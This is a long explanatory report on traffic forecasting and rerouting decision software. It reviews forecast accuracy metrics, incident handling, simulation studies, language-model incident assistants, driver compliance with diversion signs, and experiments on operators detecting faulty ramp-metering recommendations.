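Tu and colleagues found that models published between 2022 and 2025 did no better than older graph models. Once every model had the same information about road distances, a network with 61,000 adjustable values was practically as accurate as one with almost two million. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a much simpler method that took about a minute to train, came within 0.04 mph of the best model in forecasts for the next hour. The researchers had only 15 days of training data, and they note that the more complex models might benefit from more.

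A complex model can forecast less accurately than a very simple one. In the simulations for *A Collision-Aware Predictive Rerouting Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), using either the latest reading or the historical average as the forecast could give a lower overall error than DCRNN. An agency should therefore ask a supplier how much better its forecasts are than these two baselines, since an error of 3 mph is hard to judge without that comparison.

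The main recent development is large models pretrained on many kinds of time-series data, which an agency can apply to its own roads without further training. *GAS-PFN* (Natter, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these with its own model, pretrained on artificial data that imitates the spread of traffic through real road networks. The table shows mean absolute errors in miles per hour.

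| Model | Los Angeles, up to 30 min | Up to 60 min | Bay Area, up to 30 min | Up to 60 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 3.68 | 4.38 | 1.61 | 2.24 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 3.80 | 4.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 |
| GAS-PFN | 3.97 | 4.83 | 1.73 | 2.21 |
| Moirai-2 | 4.23 | 5.30 | 1.74 | 2.36 |

These figures average the errors at every step up to the horizon, while DCRNN's figures give the error at the horizon only, so the two tables are not directly comparable. General-purpose models did best on most of these speed forecasts. GAS-PFN did best on nearly all the forecasts for four other Californian test sets, which record traffic flow.

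Pretrained models have also beaten models trained on the target data. *TopoST* (2026) reports the best result in 17 of 18 comparisons with ten such models. The tests used one day of readings to forecast the whole next day. A forecast like that could help a manager plan shifts, but the results do not show that the model can warn an operator 15 minutes before a jam.

### What a low average error can hide

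Suppose a road runs at 60 mph 95 per cent of the time and at 20 mph the other 5 per cent. A constant forecast of 60 mph is exactly right 95 per cent of the time and 40 mph too high the rest. Its mean absolute error is 0.05 × 40, or 2 mph, which would look respectable in either table above even though the forecast misses every jam.

A forecast that gets every jam exactly right but is off by 3 mph whenever traffic is flowing freely has a mean absolute error of 0.95 × 3, or 2.85 mph, which is worse than that of "always 60". Root mean square error ranks the two more usefully, at 2.9 mph for the forecast that catches the jams and 8.9 mph for the one that misses them.

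Kralj, Giaretta and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction*, used the Bay Area data to show that a forecast can miss every sudden change in speed and still have a lower mean absolute error than one that catches them all. They defined a sudden change as a speed at least 20 mph above or below one recorded in the previous hour, and counted it as caught if the forecast was within 10 mph of the actual speed. They made two artificial forecasts by altering the true speeds. The first missed every sudden change but was otherwise perfect, and its mean absolute error was 0.09 mph. The second caught every sudden change but had small random errors throughout, and its mean absolute error was 1.53 mph.

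They also tested real forecasts from a graph model they had trained across several local computers. A typical set of Bay Area results follows.

| Horizon | Mean absolute error | Sudden changes caught |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.53 mph | 57% |
| 30 minutes | 2.03 mph | 46% |
| 60 minutes | 2.70 mph | 34% |

At 15 minutes, the real forecast missed 43 per cent of sudden changes but had the same mean absolute error as the artificial forecast that caught them all. Such changes made up only about 0.3 per cent of the readings, so they hardly affected the average. When the researchers withheld data from neighbouring areas, the error at 60 minutes rose only from 2.70 to 2.78 mph, but the share of sudden changes caught fell from 34 to 29 per cent.

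Their measure has weaknesses too. It counts recoveries as well as slowdowns, and it does not penalise false alarms, so a model could score well while forecasting some jams that never form.

The Dallas forecasts were also less accurate in congestion. On links without detectors where the true speed was below 45 mph, the historical average had a root mean square error of 12.5 mph for the next hour. The best method reduced this only to 11.6 mph, more than twice the error for all traffic.

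### Incidents, bad weather and special events

Models miss sudden changes partly because their training data mix ordinary days with crashes and breakdowns, often without labels to separate them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* that training on this mixture produces forecasts that fall between normal and disrupted traffic and smooth away the sharp drop after a crash.

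Suppose the current readings imply a 30 per cent chance that speed will be 20 mph in half an hour and a 70 per cent chance that it will be 60 mph. The best single forecast is 48 mph (the mean) if training minimises squared error, and 60 mph (the median) if it minimises absolute error. Neither forecast indicates a jam, even though there is a 30 per cent chance of one.

Incident reports can supply some of the missing information. Fan and colleagues' model uses the type and position of each new incident to estimate its effect at every detector, then lowers that estimate over time. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Transportation*, added accident records to data from 1,843 highway links in Tokyo and more than 3,000 detectors in California. They report that their model beat STAEformer, a leading recent model, in both normal and incident conditions.

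These models can use an incident report only after someone has made it. Fan and colleagues' forecasting task gives the model the details of an incident at the moment it occurs, but a control room may hear about a crash late or record it in the wrong place. Their method could therefore be less accurate in use than in a test.

Percentage errors can also make forecasts during incidents look better than they are. In *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* (2026), the average travel-time error was 9.67 per cent over the whole test but 6.45 per cent while a blockage was active. The percentage was lower during blockages because trips took longer, while the error in seconds was no smaller. For example, a two-minute error is 10 per cent of a 20-minute trip, but less than 7 per cent if a blockage lengthens the trip to 30 minutes.

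Traffic forecasts for bad weather and special events are harder to score because an archive may contain few such periods. Data recorded in Los Angeles between March and June, for example, includes no snow and little rain. Tu and colleagues tested on four consecutive weekdays in October 2024 and acknowledge that their data under-represents incidents, weather and seasonal effects. In slides from March 2024, the Federal Highway Administration placed real-time prediction for road weather management at the same early research stage as prediction for incidents.

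Even a city that scored forecasts for unusual events separately would need years of data to judge their accuracy. If a model correctly forecast the congestion in seven out of ten storms, its true success rate could plausibly be between 35 and 93 per cent. The same problem arises with concerts and football matches, unless they are frequent enough to be part of the normal traffic pattern. A good average score therefore gives an operator little reason to trust a forecast during a flood.

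### Missing detectors and unfamiliar roads

Many tests assume that every detector is working. In the Dallas area's archive for September 2022, 89 per cent of the links with detectors reported in a typical hour, and a system-wide outage left only 5 per cent reporting on one day.

Hamad, Mutahir and colleagues (2026), in *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures*, measured how missing readings affect forecasts. They trained four models on complete data from two Californian test sets, then replaced the readings of randomly chosen detectors with zeros. The models forecast speed, flow and occupancy (the share of time a vehicle is over the detector) for the following hour. The researchers considered a model unusable once its error exceeded about 10 per cent of the average values. Depending on the model and the test set, this happened when 4 to 16 per cent of the detectors were missing.

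D2STGNN was the most accurate of the four models with complete data, but also the most sensitive to missing data. On one test set, its error quadrupled when a tenth of the detectors were missing, and it dropped from first place to last. If an agency's detectors were as unreliable as those around Dallas, choosing D2STGNN from a published ranking might have given it the worst of the four forecasts in an ordinary hour.

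Replacing missing readings with zeros is a harsh test, though, because the models were trained on complete data and received no separate signal that a detector had failed. Tu and colleagues gave their models such a signal. When they removed half the detectors and retrained, the best model's error for the current hour on links without a detector rose only from 4.25 to 4.52 mph. The software's design therefore affects how much an outage increases error. Neither test covers a detector that keeps reporting a normal speed after traffic has stopped. Hamad and colleagues deliberately excluded faults of that kind.

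On roads that never had a detector, accuracy depends on the distance to the nearest one. Within a mile, Tu and colleagues' best model had an error of 2.84 mph for the current hour, compared with 5.96 mph for the historical average. Its error was 14 per cent lower than the historical average's between one and three miles away, and 3 per cent lower between three and ten miles away. A queue that forms between two distant detectors does not appear in the readings until it reaches one of them. The map may still show a speed there, but it is mostly a guess from past traffic, so operators need to see which links have live data.

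A forecasting model has had no training on a road with a new detector. Natter and colleagues compared GAS-PFN with SCPT, a model that trains on some of a network's roads and forecasts the others. For forecasts up to 60 minutes ahead, GAS-PFN's mean squared error was on average 34.7 per cent lower than SCPT's when SCPT had trained on a tenth of the roads, and 11.1 per cent lower when it had trained on three-tenths. GAS-PFN needs no training on the new road, but the researchers gave it 32 examples of past traffic from each detector, so a new detector would have to collect some readings first.

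### Turning a forecast into an alert

For a speed forecast, the alert threshold can be a share of the road's usual free-flowing speed. Around Dallas, a road link counts as congested when its speed is below 60 per cent of a reference speed close to that of free-flowing traffic at night. If the reference speed is 65 mph, the threshold is 39 mph. Tu and colleagues scored the resulting congestion flags on links without detectors.

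| Forecast | Flags that were right | Congested hours caught |
|---|---|---|
| Current hour, historical average | 78% | 70% |
| Current hour, best model | 84% | 79% |
| Next hour, historical average | 78% | 70% |
| Next hour, best model | 79% | 73% |

About four in five of the best model's flags for the next hour were right. This precision is far higher than in the earlier example of alerts for the start of a jam, mainly because congested hours are more common than onsets. But a list of typical speeds by time of day did almost as well. An experienced operator already knows which roads jam every evening, so she would learn nothing new from most of the correct flags. To measure what the forecast adds, an agency would have to score it on congestion that is unusual for the time of day.

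A single forecast speed also doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is. In the case with a 30 per cent chance of a jam, the two possible forecasts were 48 and 60 mph, both above the 39 mph threshold, so the software would raise no alert. Yet with the costs assumed in the earlier diversion example, a probability above 25 per cent justified diverting traffic. Software that forecast the probability of congestion could alert the operator in such a case.

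She could rely on that probability only if it were calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. To check this, an agency can take every occasion when the software gave 70 per cent and count how often congestion followed. Even if the system is calibrated, congestion could easily follow on anywhere from 61 to 79 of 100 such occasions, so the agency needs many more to detect a small calibration error.

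A forecast can be perfectly calibrated and still useless if, on the road that is jammed 5 per cent of the time, it always gives a 5 per cent chance of a jam. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell jams from free flow. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The constant 5 per cent forecast scores 0.0475, while a calibrated forecast that gives 70 per cent in one interval out of 20 and about 1.6 per cent in the others scores about 0.025. A forecast that always gives a zero chance scores 0.05, which also looks low, so a Brier score, like a speed error, needs to be compared with that of a simple baseline.

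Software can also give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual speed a stated share of the time. On the same road, a range of 55 to 65 mph contains the speed 95 per cent of the time, so it has the right coverage for a 95 per cent interval, even though the speed is outside the range during every jam.

*When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* (2026) recommends checking reliability separately for conditions known when the decision is made, such as the current queue or the predicted load. Sorting past cases by how busy the road later became shows where the large errors were, but an operator doesn't yet know how busy the road will become. Tu and colleagues' models predicted only single speed values, so their results provide no evidence about calibration.

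### From a better forecast to a better decision

More accurate forecasts do not always lead to better decisions. *When better traffic forecasts fail to improve signal control* points out that a 4 per cent reduction in mean absolute error may not occur at the few junctions where the choice of signal timing matters. The paper recommends first testing a signal controller with perfect knowledge of future traffic. If the controller cannot shorten queues even then, a better forecast will not help. Similarly, an operator who receives a perfect warning about the expressway has nowhere to send the traffic if the parallel street is already full.

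The error score also doesn't measure whether the operator has enough time to act. If she has 15 minutes' warning, and spends two minutes checking a camera and ten agreeing a diversion with the neighbouring authority, only three minutes remain before the jam forms, and some drivers will already have passed the exit. An hour's warning would be enough, but the model in Kralj and colleagues' test predicted only about a third of sudden changes that far ahead. The most useful forecast horizon depends on how quickly the control room can act, which an archive of speeds does not record.

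Recorded traffic data reflect the effects of what operators did at the time, but often do not include a record of their actions. If an operator diverted traffic and prevented a jam, a model's warning of that jam counts as a false alarm in the test. Researchers need a simulation or a live trial to learn how traffic would have changed if people had acted on the new forecast. Because no operator saw the forecasts, the test also cannot show how many wrong ones operators would have caught or how many right ones they would have rejected.

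## Simulation studies of rerouting recommendations

Researchers can simulate the same hour of traffic with and without a diversion, a comparison that recorded data do not allow. Many use microsimulation, which models individual vehicles moving through a road network. Some control rooms also run simulations during an incident so the operator can compare plans before choosing one.

### Rules, simulations and learned models

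The simplest software uses rules to select from a library of prepared actions. In Maryland, according to the Federal Highway Administration, the software works out driving directions from every roadside sign to the incident. It keeps the signs from which a driver could get there in a few turns, ranks them, and drafts a message for each. The operator can display the directions on a map to see why the software picked a sign, then edit the message or reject it. The rules don't estimate how much the messages would shorten the queue. They also need current road data. Dallas updated its list of new roads and speed limits every quarter, so a change could be missing from the software for up to three months.

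San Diego's system for Interstate 15 adds microsimulation to compare plans. When congestion passes a threshold, or the software predicts that it soon will, the system uses rules to generate several candidate plans. The rules call for an aggressive plan when demand is heavy and the incident is serious, and a conservative one when demand is light and the incident is minor. The simulation predicts traffic 15 and 30 minutes ahead under each plan. The operator chooses from all the simulated plans, each with a score based on how many people it would move through the corridor. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Agencies that manage multimodal transportation corridors can use AMS methodology* (2018), simulation also helped San Diego refine its stored plans.

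An operator can check only some of the inputs to such a score. A camera shows whether the simulation has the right number of blocked lanes, and a phone call can confirm that the parallel street is open. She can't check the assumed compliance rate, because drivers haven't seen the signs yet. If the simulation underestimates demand equally for every plan, the ranking of plans may still be right. A wrong compliance rate is more likely to change the ranking, because it affects plans that divert traffic but not plans that only retime signals.

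Simulating each rerouting plan takes time, but large computers can do it quickly. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) used parallel computers to simulate a day of traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area in three minutes, with 19 million trips and half the vehicles able to reroute.

A model trained on simulation results can replace the simulation and give an answer within seconds using less computation. The model in *A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* was trained on simulated lane blockages in Nashville and forecasts travel times on twelve routes in about 53 milliseconds. Its error was 9.67 per cent in the main test and 13.62 per cent for blockages at 30 places that were not in its training data. The main test figure is optimistic because many test cases shared 14 of their 15 minutes with a training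 case.

The Nashville model's inputs are vehicle counts and whether an incident is active. They don't include a proposed diversion, so the model can't yet compare plans. An agency would first have to train it on simulations in which traffic diverts. The operator would then see a travel time for each plan, but no rule or simulated vehicles she could inspect. She could compare the model's recent forecasts with actual travel times and check whether its training covered incidents at that location.

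### Language-model assistants

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read an incident report and propose a response in ordinary language. Cercola, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the loop in traffic incident management on highway*, tested two designs on past incidents from the Italian motorway company Autostrade per l'Italia. In one, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read similar incidents and extracts from the company's 600-page manual, then wrote the list of actions. In the other, a conventional optimisation program chose the actions, and language models only translated the incident description into structured data and the program's answer back into prose.

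The program looked for the quickest sequence of actions that had resolved a similar incident. It added a penalty to each action, equal to the average time an action takes divided by the number of times operators had taken that particular action. If the average is ten minutes, an action with one precedent gets a ten-minute penalty and an action with 100 precedents gets a six-second penalty. The penalty makes unusual advice less likely, but it also favours what operators have often done, whether or not it worked well.

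Both designs mostly gave answers close to the manual's. When the researchers made small changes to the incident descriptions that should not have affected the response, the language model working alone changed its answer more often than the other design. Newer models may be more consistent. The test scored how closely the proposed actions matched the manual's wording, so it can't show whether a plan would have cleared the road sooner. Both designs show the operator a list of actions, an estimated time to resolution and the probability of a further event. She can check the actions against the manual, but she would need to see the past incidents behind the estimates to judge them.

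In *SimTIO*, Li and Ke (2026) used microsimulation to test a language model's suggestions. Their software first simulates three randomly chosen actions, typically a signal change, a speed limit and a diversion. The language model then uses the results to pick variations from a list of permitted changes, and the software also tries pairs of actions. After at most seven simulations, the software selects the plan that saves the most time at the ten worst bottlenecks. The plan must not increase delay across the network by more than 1 per cent, or time lost on neighbouring roads by more than 5 per cent. If no plan qualifies, the software recommends doing nothing.

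They ran 15 tests, with three sets of artificial traffic on each of five American road networks.

| How the software chose what to simulate | Tests with an acceptable plan | Average cut in time lost at bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 13 of 15 | 9.2% |
| Random choice | 11 of 15 | 9.0% |
| Fixed rules | 12 of 15 | 9.6% |

The differences in time saved were not statistically significant, so most of the benefit seems to come from simulating several valid actions and rejecting the bad ones. No rerouting plan was the final choice in any test. Diversions helped locally, but not enough to make up for delays elsewhere or other failures. An operator using this system could see a plan's simulated side effects, but only for the traffic the simulation assumed.

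Language models can also adjust a conventional controller. In *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026), a model identified blocked lanes from a description of an incident and set their weight in the signal controller to zero, so that the signals would not give them green time. An operator could easily check that change against a camera picture. The method reduced delays and queues in simulated accidents and roadworks for which the system's database already held relevant guidance.

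*Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 127 reports published up to August 2026. Ninety-seven described tests on recorded data or in simulation, one described a supervised live pilot, and none described sustained routine use. In the pilot, a language model proposed signal plans for ten junctions in alternate weeks over six weeks, and experts approved the routine plans. The average evening queue was about 9 per cent shorter with the model than under manual control (31.3 against 34.5), but the pilot's report does not give the unit or adjust for differences in traffic between the weeks.

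The survey recommends independently checking an incident's location and direction, whether any facts are missing, and whether the necessary resources are available. It also warns that confident wording and plausible reasoning can encourage over-reliance. In one study it covers, a system produced traffic warnings in the correct format but was poor at identifying which lanes were open. A well-formatted message may therefore be weak evidence that its content is right. *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) concludes that the evidence supports using such models to retrieve data, explain incidents and suggest strategies, but does not show that they control traffic better than specialised methods.

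### How many drivers should divert

Suppose 3,000 vehicles an hour approach an incident that has cut the main road's capacity to 2,000, and the alternative road has room for 1,000 more. One third of drivers should divert, because any other share leaves one road with a growing queue and the other with unused capacity.

| Share diverting | Growth of main-road queue, vehicles an hour | Growth of alternative's queue, vehicles an hour | Unused capacity, vehicles an hour |
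|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 700 | 0 | 700 on the alternative |
| 28% | 160 | 0 | 160 on the alternative |
| 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 200 | 200 on the main road |
| 60% | 0 | 800 | 800 on the main road |

Each percentage point above or below one third adds 30 vehicles an hour to one of the queues. The diversion therefore does slightly more harm at 60 per cent than at 10 per cent, although an agency that counted only how many drivers followed the sign would judge the 60 per cent result a great success.

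The alternative road's spare capacity also changes during the day. If school traffic reduces it from 1,000 to 600 vehicles an hour, the two roads together can take only 2,600, and queues grow by at least 400 vehicles an hour whatever the operator does. Any diversion share from 20 to 33 per cent keeps growth at that minimum, but the share determines where the queue forms. At 20 per cent it is all on the main road, and at 33 per cent it is all on the alternative. The agency can therefore divert 20 per cent to keep the queue away from the school without making it longer overall.

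Navigation apps may divert drivers before the operator does, so the sign should divert fewer. If apps have already moved 600 of the 3,000 vehicles, the sign should divert only 400 of the remaining 2,400, or one in six. If the operator still aims for one in three, another 800 leave, and the queue on the alternative route grows by 400 vehicles an hour while the main road has spare capacity. The operator needs a count of the vehicles already leaving at the exit, which a speed map does not provide.

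### How many drivers follow the sign

Drivers' measured responses vary widely. Zhao and Lan (2026), in *Emergency Routing Signs Pilot on the I-81 Corridor in the Staunton Area*, used a baseline compliance rate of 28 per cent for detours around closures in Virginia. *Effectiveness of Variable Message Signs on Utah Roadways* (2025) found that crash messages increased the share of drivers leaving the freeway by 18 per cent across eight crashes. This increase is relative, so if 10 per cent of drivers normally take an exit, 11.8 per cent would take it when a crash message is shown. The Utah messages rarely named a route or an exit. The Utah paper also reviews a study in which 20 per cent of vehicles followed a recommended route, based on only three hours of observation, and another that found no significant effect.

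In the worked example, the Virginia rate would come close to the ideal and the Utah increase would barely help. An operator can't assume that either figure will apply to her road, because the message, the visible queue and drivers' knowledge of other routes differ from road to road. Drivers facing a full closure also have more reason to leave than those facing a slow lane.

Starting the diversion early may matter more than diverting exactly the right share of traffic. Virginia's permanent signs let staff start a detour about an hour sooner than temporary ones. With the example's numbers, the main-road queue grows by 1,000 vehicles an hour without a diversion and by 160 at 28 per cent compliance, so an hour's delay adds 840 vehicles. Zhao and Lan also found that staff needed a better way to guide drivers when the queue stretched back past the exit where the detour began.

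Researchers who simulate incidents have to choose a compliance rate or a model of how drivers decide. In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2025), 70 per cent of drivers had access to an information service that broadcast every five minutes, with a 50 per cent chance of detection. If access and detection are independent, about 35 per cent of drivers would learn of the incident from any one broadcast. The simulated drivers then compared routes using travel time estimates with errors of 1 to 20 per cent. Each assumption is plausible, but changing any of them changes how many vehicles divert.

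High compliance can make congestion worse if everyone gets the same advice. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, modelled a short road with a capacity of 900 vehicles an hour and a longer one with a capacity of 1,800. Together, the roads could easily carry the demand of 2,100 vehicles an hour. About a third of drivers without an app took the short road, while app users tended to take whichever was faster. If 15 per cent of drivers have an app and all of them choose the short road, it gets about 904 vehicles an hour (315 app users and 589 others), just over its capacity. A queue then grows at the entrance, even though the longer road has space.

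When app users followed the advice less strictly, the short road did not fill up until nearly everyone had an app. In a microsimulation by the same researchers, the short road also filled up as app use rose, but the queue at the entrance levelled off. In their simpler model, the queue grew without limit.

### Traffic that swings between routes

Drivers can also overreact together when their information is out of date. Suppose the sign in the worked example changes every ten minutes, and 60 per cent of drivers leave the main road when the diversion message is on, compared with 10 per cent when it is off. After ten minutes with the message on, 133 vehicles are queuing on the alternative. The operator sees this and turns the message off, and ten minutes later 117 vehicles are queuing on the main road. The average diversion share is 35 per cent, which is almost ideal, but each time the sign changes,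 one road has a queue of more than 110 vehicles.

Researchers have known about these swings for decades. *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas* describes a planner that moved every trip it rerouted to the faster of two roads, which made that road the slower one in the next run. Davis (2009), in *Realizing Wardrop Equilbria with Real-Time Traffic Information*, simulated a stalled vehicle blocking one lane of a two-lane highway that had a slower bypass. Drivers chose a route by the latest travel times, which came from vehicles that had already finished the trip, so the number of vehicles on the highway rose before the reported delay did. Travel time on the highway rose and fell in cycles of about 17 minutes.

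Davis then sent drivers to the bypass whenever it held fewer vehicles than the highway. Traffic became steady, because vehicle counts show a build-up sooner than completed trips do. In another version, the control system kept the number of vehicles on the highway near a target. With a target of 25 vehicles, the jam cleared and the highway trip took 111 seconds on average. With a target of 30, the jam persisted and the trip took 120 seconds, about the same as on the bypass. The lower target was better for drivers as a whole, but those sent to the bypass often had a longer trip than those who stayed. Davis assumed that everyone obeyed the sign, but these drivers would have had a reason to ignore it.

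Other modelling studies suggest ways to reduce the swings without controlling each driver. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) found that delayed information could make the swings grow until both routes were congested. Averaging travel times over a longer period reduced the risk, as did withholding the information from some drivers. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020) proposed limiting how quickly drivers react to congestion. An operator could try something similar by posting the diversion on some signs first and adding others only if the exit count stays too low. However, apps may be reacting at the same time, sending drivers back to the main road as it speeds up.

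### What a travel-time score leaves out

The rerouting plan with the lowest average travel time may still be a bad one. If a plan sends 1,000 more vehicles an hour down a side street with room for them, an extra vehicle passes any homes or schools there every 3.6 seconds on average. Average travel time reflects this harm only if the extra vehicles slow traffic. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) describes how navigation apps move traffic from freeways to arterial roads that were not designed for it, where traffic lights and stop signs make it less efficient.

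Counting vehicles instead of people also understates delays to bus passengers. Suppose a diversion saves 2,000 cars one minute each but delays ten buses by six minutes each. The net saving is 1,940 vehicle-minutes. But if each car carries one person and each bus carries 40, drivers save 2,000 person-minutes while bus passengers lose 2,400. San Diego's score, which counts people, could reflect this loss.

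Even a score that counts people gives no extra weight to an ambulance. In one simulation that Li, Wang and colleagues reviewed, a controller cut emergency vehicles' average wait from 22.0 to 7.5 seconds but made ordinary trips longer, so it would have looked like a failure if judged only by average travel time.

An agency can instead set limits that no time saving can override, such as a ban on diverting traffic past a hospital entrance. Li and Ke's 5 per cent limit for neighbouring roads is one such limit, but it applies to the total time lost on all of them, so delays on one small street could become much worse while the total stays within the limit.

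### What a simulation can get wrong

The way a simulation treats vehicles that cannot enter a road can reverse its results. *Prediction feedback in intelligent traffic systems* (2009) describes a widely used two-route model that deletes a new vehicle if its chosen road is too full to enter. In the microsimulation by Toso and colleagues, total travel time on the two roads kept falling at high levels of app use because fewer vehicles could get onto them. The total excluded the vehicles waiting on the access road, so an operator who saw only that total would choose the plan with the worst queue.

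Averaging over completed trips causes the same problem, since it leaves out vehicles still stuck when the simulation ends. *GNN-Guided Network Reduction for Centralized Urban Traffic Routing* (2026) addresses this by dividing the average trip time by the percentage of vehicles that arrive. If trips average 20 minutes under two plans, but 90 per cent of vehicles arrive under the first and 60 per cent under the second, the second scores 50 per cent worse. According to the paper, its scenarios are stress tests, not typical traffic, and a better result from its route optimiser may not bring an equal improvement in simulated traffic.

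Results also depend on chance. In the Nashville simulations, travel times differed by 7.4 per cent, or 1.3 minutes, between runs that were identical except for the random numbers that generated the traffic, so a plan that appears to save one minute in a single run may save nothing.

More runs reduce this random error, but they don't correct a wrong assumption about demand or compliance. Li and Ke did not match their artificial traffic to real counts, so their percentages are weak evidence of how much time a real city would save. An agency can test its own simulation by reproducing a past diversion and comparing the simulated flows with the recorded ones, including on side streets.

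These simulations also leave out the operator. Suppose a plan saves 100 vehicle-hours if it starts at once. If the operator approves it in 80 per cent of cases, after a delay that reduces the saving by 20 vehicle-hours, the average saving is 64 vehicle-hours. The operator may also reject bad plans that take effect in the simulation, so the software could perform better or worse in use than in simulation.

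### When a successful diversion looks like a false alarm

As in tests on recorded data, a correct warning looks like a false alarm if a diversion prevented the jam and the control-room log leaves out the operator's actions. Suppose the software raises 100 alerts, and 60 of them would have come true if nobody had acted. Operators divert traffic every time and prevent 40 of the 60 jams. The log then shows 20 jams after 100 alerts, so the measured precision is 20 per cent instead of 60, and it would be lower still if the diversions had prevented more jams.

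Retraining on this log can make the software worse. The new version estimates only a 20 per cent chance that a jam will follow this traffic pattern. If it raises alerts only when the chance is above 50 per cent, it stops warning operators, they stop diverting traffic, and the jams return. The alerts resume after the next retraining.

The log can also make a wrong alert look correct. If a needless diversion congests the parallel street, an evaluator who counts any nearby congestion will record the alert as correct.

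Control rooms should therefore log what the operator did and when, but evaluators can't simply discard the alerts that led to a diversion, because operators are more likely to act on alerts that camera footage supports. If they divert traffic for 50 of the 60 true alerts and none of the 40 false ones, only ten of the remaining 50 alerts are true, and precision again appears to be 20 per cent.

Developers can instead include the operator's action as an input, so that the model can forecast traffic with and without a diversion. The training data must then include examples of both choices in similar traffic. If operators always divert traffic when two lanes close on a weekday evening, the records contain no evidence of what happens when they don't.

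*A Graph Neural Network Surrogate Model for Incident-Based Travel Time Prediction* points out that nobody can observe what travel times would have been without a real incident. Simulation can estimate them. The Nashville researchers ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with a blockage and once without. The same vehicles made the same trips in both, so the difference between the runs showed the delay that the blockage caused. An agency could compare runs with and without a diversion in the same way, but it should first check that the run with the diversion matches what happened on the road.

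A live trial relies less on assumptions about drivers than a simulation does. The software could choose at random whether to divert traffic at once or wait until a queue forms, but only for alerts where the operator considers either option acceptable. Suppose jams follow 20 of 100 alerts with an immediate diversion and 60 of 100 without one. The second group gives a precision of about 60 per cent for the alerts, and the difference between the groups suggests that immediate diversion prevents about 40 jams per 100 alerts, with a plausible range of 28 to 52. Because waiting would leave some drivers in jams that a diversion could have prevented, an agency might delay diversion for only one alert in ten, although the trial would then take longer.

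## Experiments on simulated road traffic control

Researchers can plant mistakes in a simulated control room to see whether operators notice that a recommended plan is wrong, which a simulation of traffic alone cannot show. Very few have done this for road traffic. The fullest account is *Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018), a University of Birmingham thesis with three experiments that Natan Morar ran with Chris Baber and other colleagues. In the 1990s, the US Federal Highway Administration sponsored a series of experiments on a larger simulator at Georgia Tech.

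### The control room in Grenoble

The Birmingham task was based on work in a Grenoble control room, where a French road authority monitors the city's ring road. The ramp-metering lights on the slip roads followed a fixed schedule for each day and hour, and operators could not adjust them. SPEEDD, a European research project, was developing software to set the metering rates from live sensor data, which would give operators the new job of noticing when the software was wrong.

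Morar considered two kinds of fault. In the first, the software could recommend the wrong rate for the data it had. In the second, it could work from bad data, or show a recommendation for one ramp beside the traffic data for another, for instance because the calculation lagged behind the display. The second kind of fault may leave the recommendation looking sensible, and the operator can catch it only by comparing different parts of the screen.

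### Mismatched panels

In the first experiment, the screen had four panels: a graph of recent traffic on a slip road, a map of the area, a diagram of 17 ramp meters, and the computer's recommendation, with buttons to accept or challenge it. The rate at which the lights let cars through had to go up if it was low and many cars were waiting, come down if it was high and few were waiting, and otherwise stay the same. Participants were to accept a recommendation only if it followed these rules and all four panels referred to the same ramp.

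Each participant did 32 trials, eight of each kind in the table. Participants should have accepted only a quarter of the recommendations, so the computer was 25 per cent reliable.

| Panels | Recommended rate | Right response | Weaker students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same ramp | Correct | Accept | Mostly right |
| Same ramp | Wrong | Challenge | Mostly right |
| Different ramps | Wrong | Challenge | Mostly right |
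| Different ramps | Correct | Challenge | Right in about 1 of 8 |

Three traffic managers from Grenoble scored 97, 100 and 97 per cent. The 16 engineering students Morar analysed, after excluding one who had misunderstood the task, scored between 69 and 100 per cent. Three of the students did as well as the managers, and the other 13 are the weaker students in the table.

Only the last row tests whether the weaker students compared the ramp numbers, and mostly they didn't. The third row doesn't show that they noticed mismatched panels, because the recommended rate was also wrong in those trials. They could get them right by checking the rate against the graph, without looking at the ramp numbers.

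Total scores do not show this, because a student who applied the rules perfectly but never compared ramp numbers would score 75 per cent, the same as one who challenged every recommendation without looking at anything.

Morar recorded the eye movements of seven students, five of them from the weaker group. Both groups usually looked at nearly all the panels, but the weaker students spent much more of their time on the graph. The two stronger students divided their time fairly evenly between the graph, the map and the diagram. Morar suggests that the weaker students expected the computer to fail at the harder job of choosing a rate, and so didn't check the simpler matter of which ramp it was using. Another possibility is what radiologists call satisfaction of search, when a doctor stops looking after finding one abnormality on a scan.

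Some of the eye-movement results rest on very little data. The stronger students switched between panels seven times on trials where they rightly accepted the recommendation, but only twice where they wrongly accepted it. The three students in that group made only one mistake between them, so the figure of two can come from only one trial.

Accepting a recommendation for the wrong ramp is a commission error, and the evidence against it was on the screen. This could be automation bias, or participants could have forgotten half of the instructions, which is easy to do after two practice trials in a session of two to five minutes. The managers' results are encouraging, but there were only three managers. If only 40 per cent of managers checked as carefully as these did, all three members of a random group would do so about 6 per cent of the time.

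### Answering before or after the computer

The second experiment varied the computer's reliability, which was 25 per cent in half the trials and 81 per cent in the other half. Participants now chose whether to raise the rate, lower it or leave it alone. They saw the computer's answer before giving their own in half the trials, and after in the other half. Either way, they then chose whether their own answer or the computer's should be final. In half the trials they also had to give a reason on a form, and the computer displayed a reason too.

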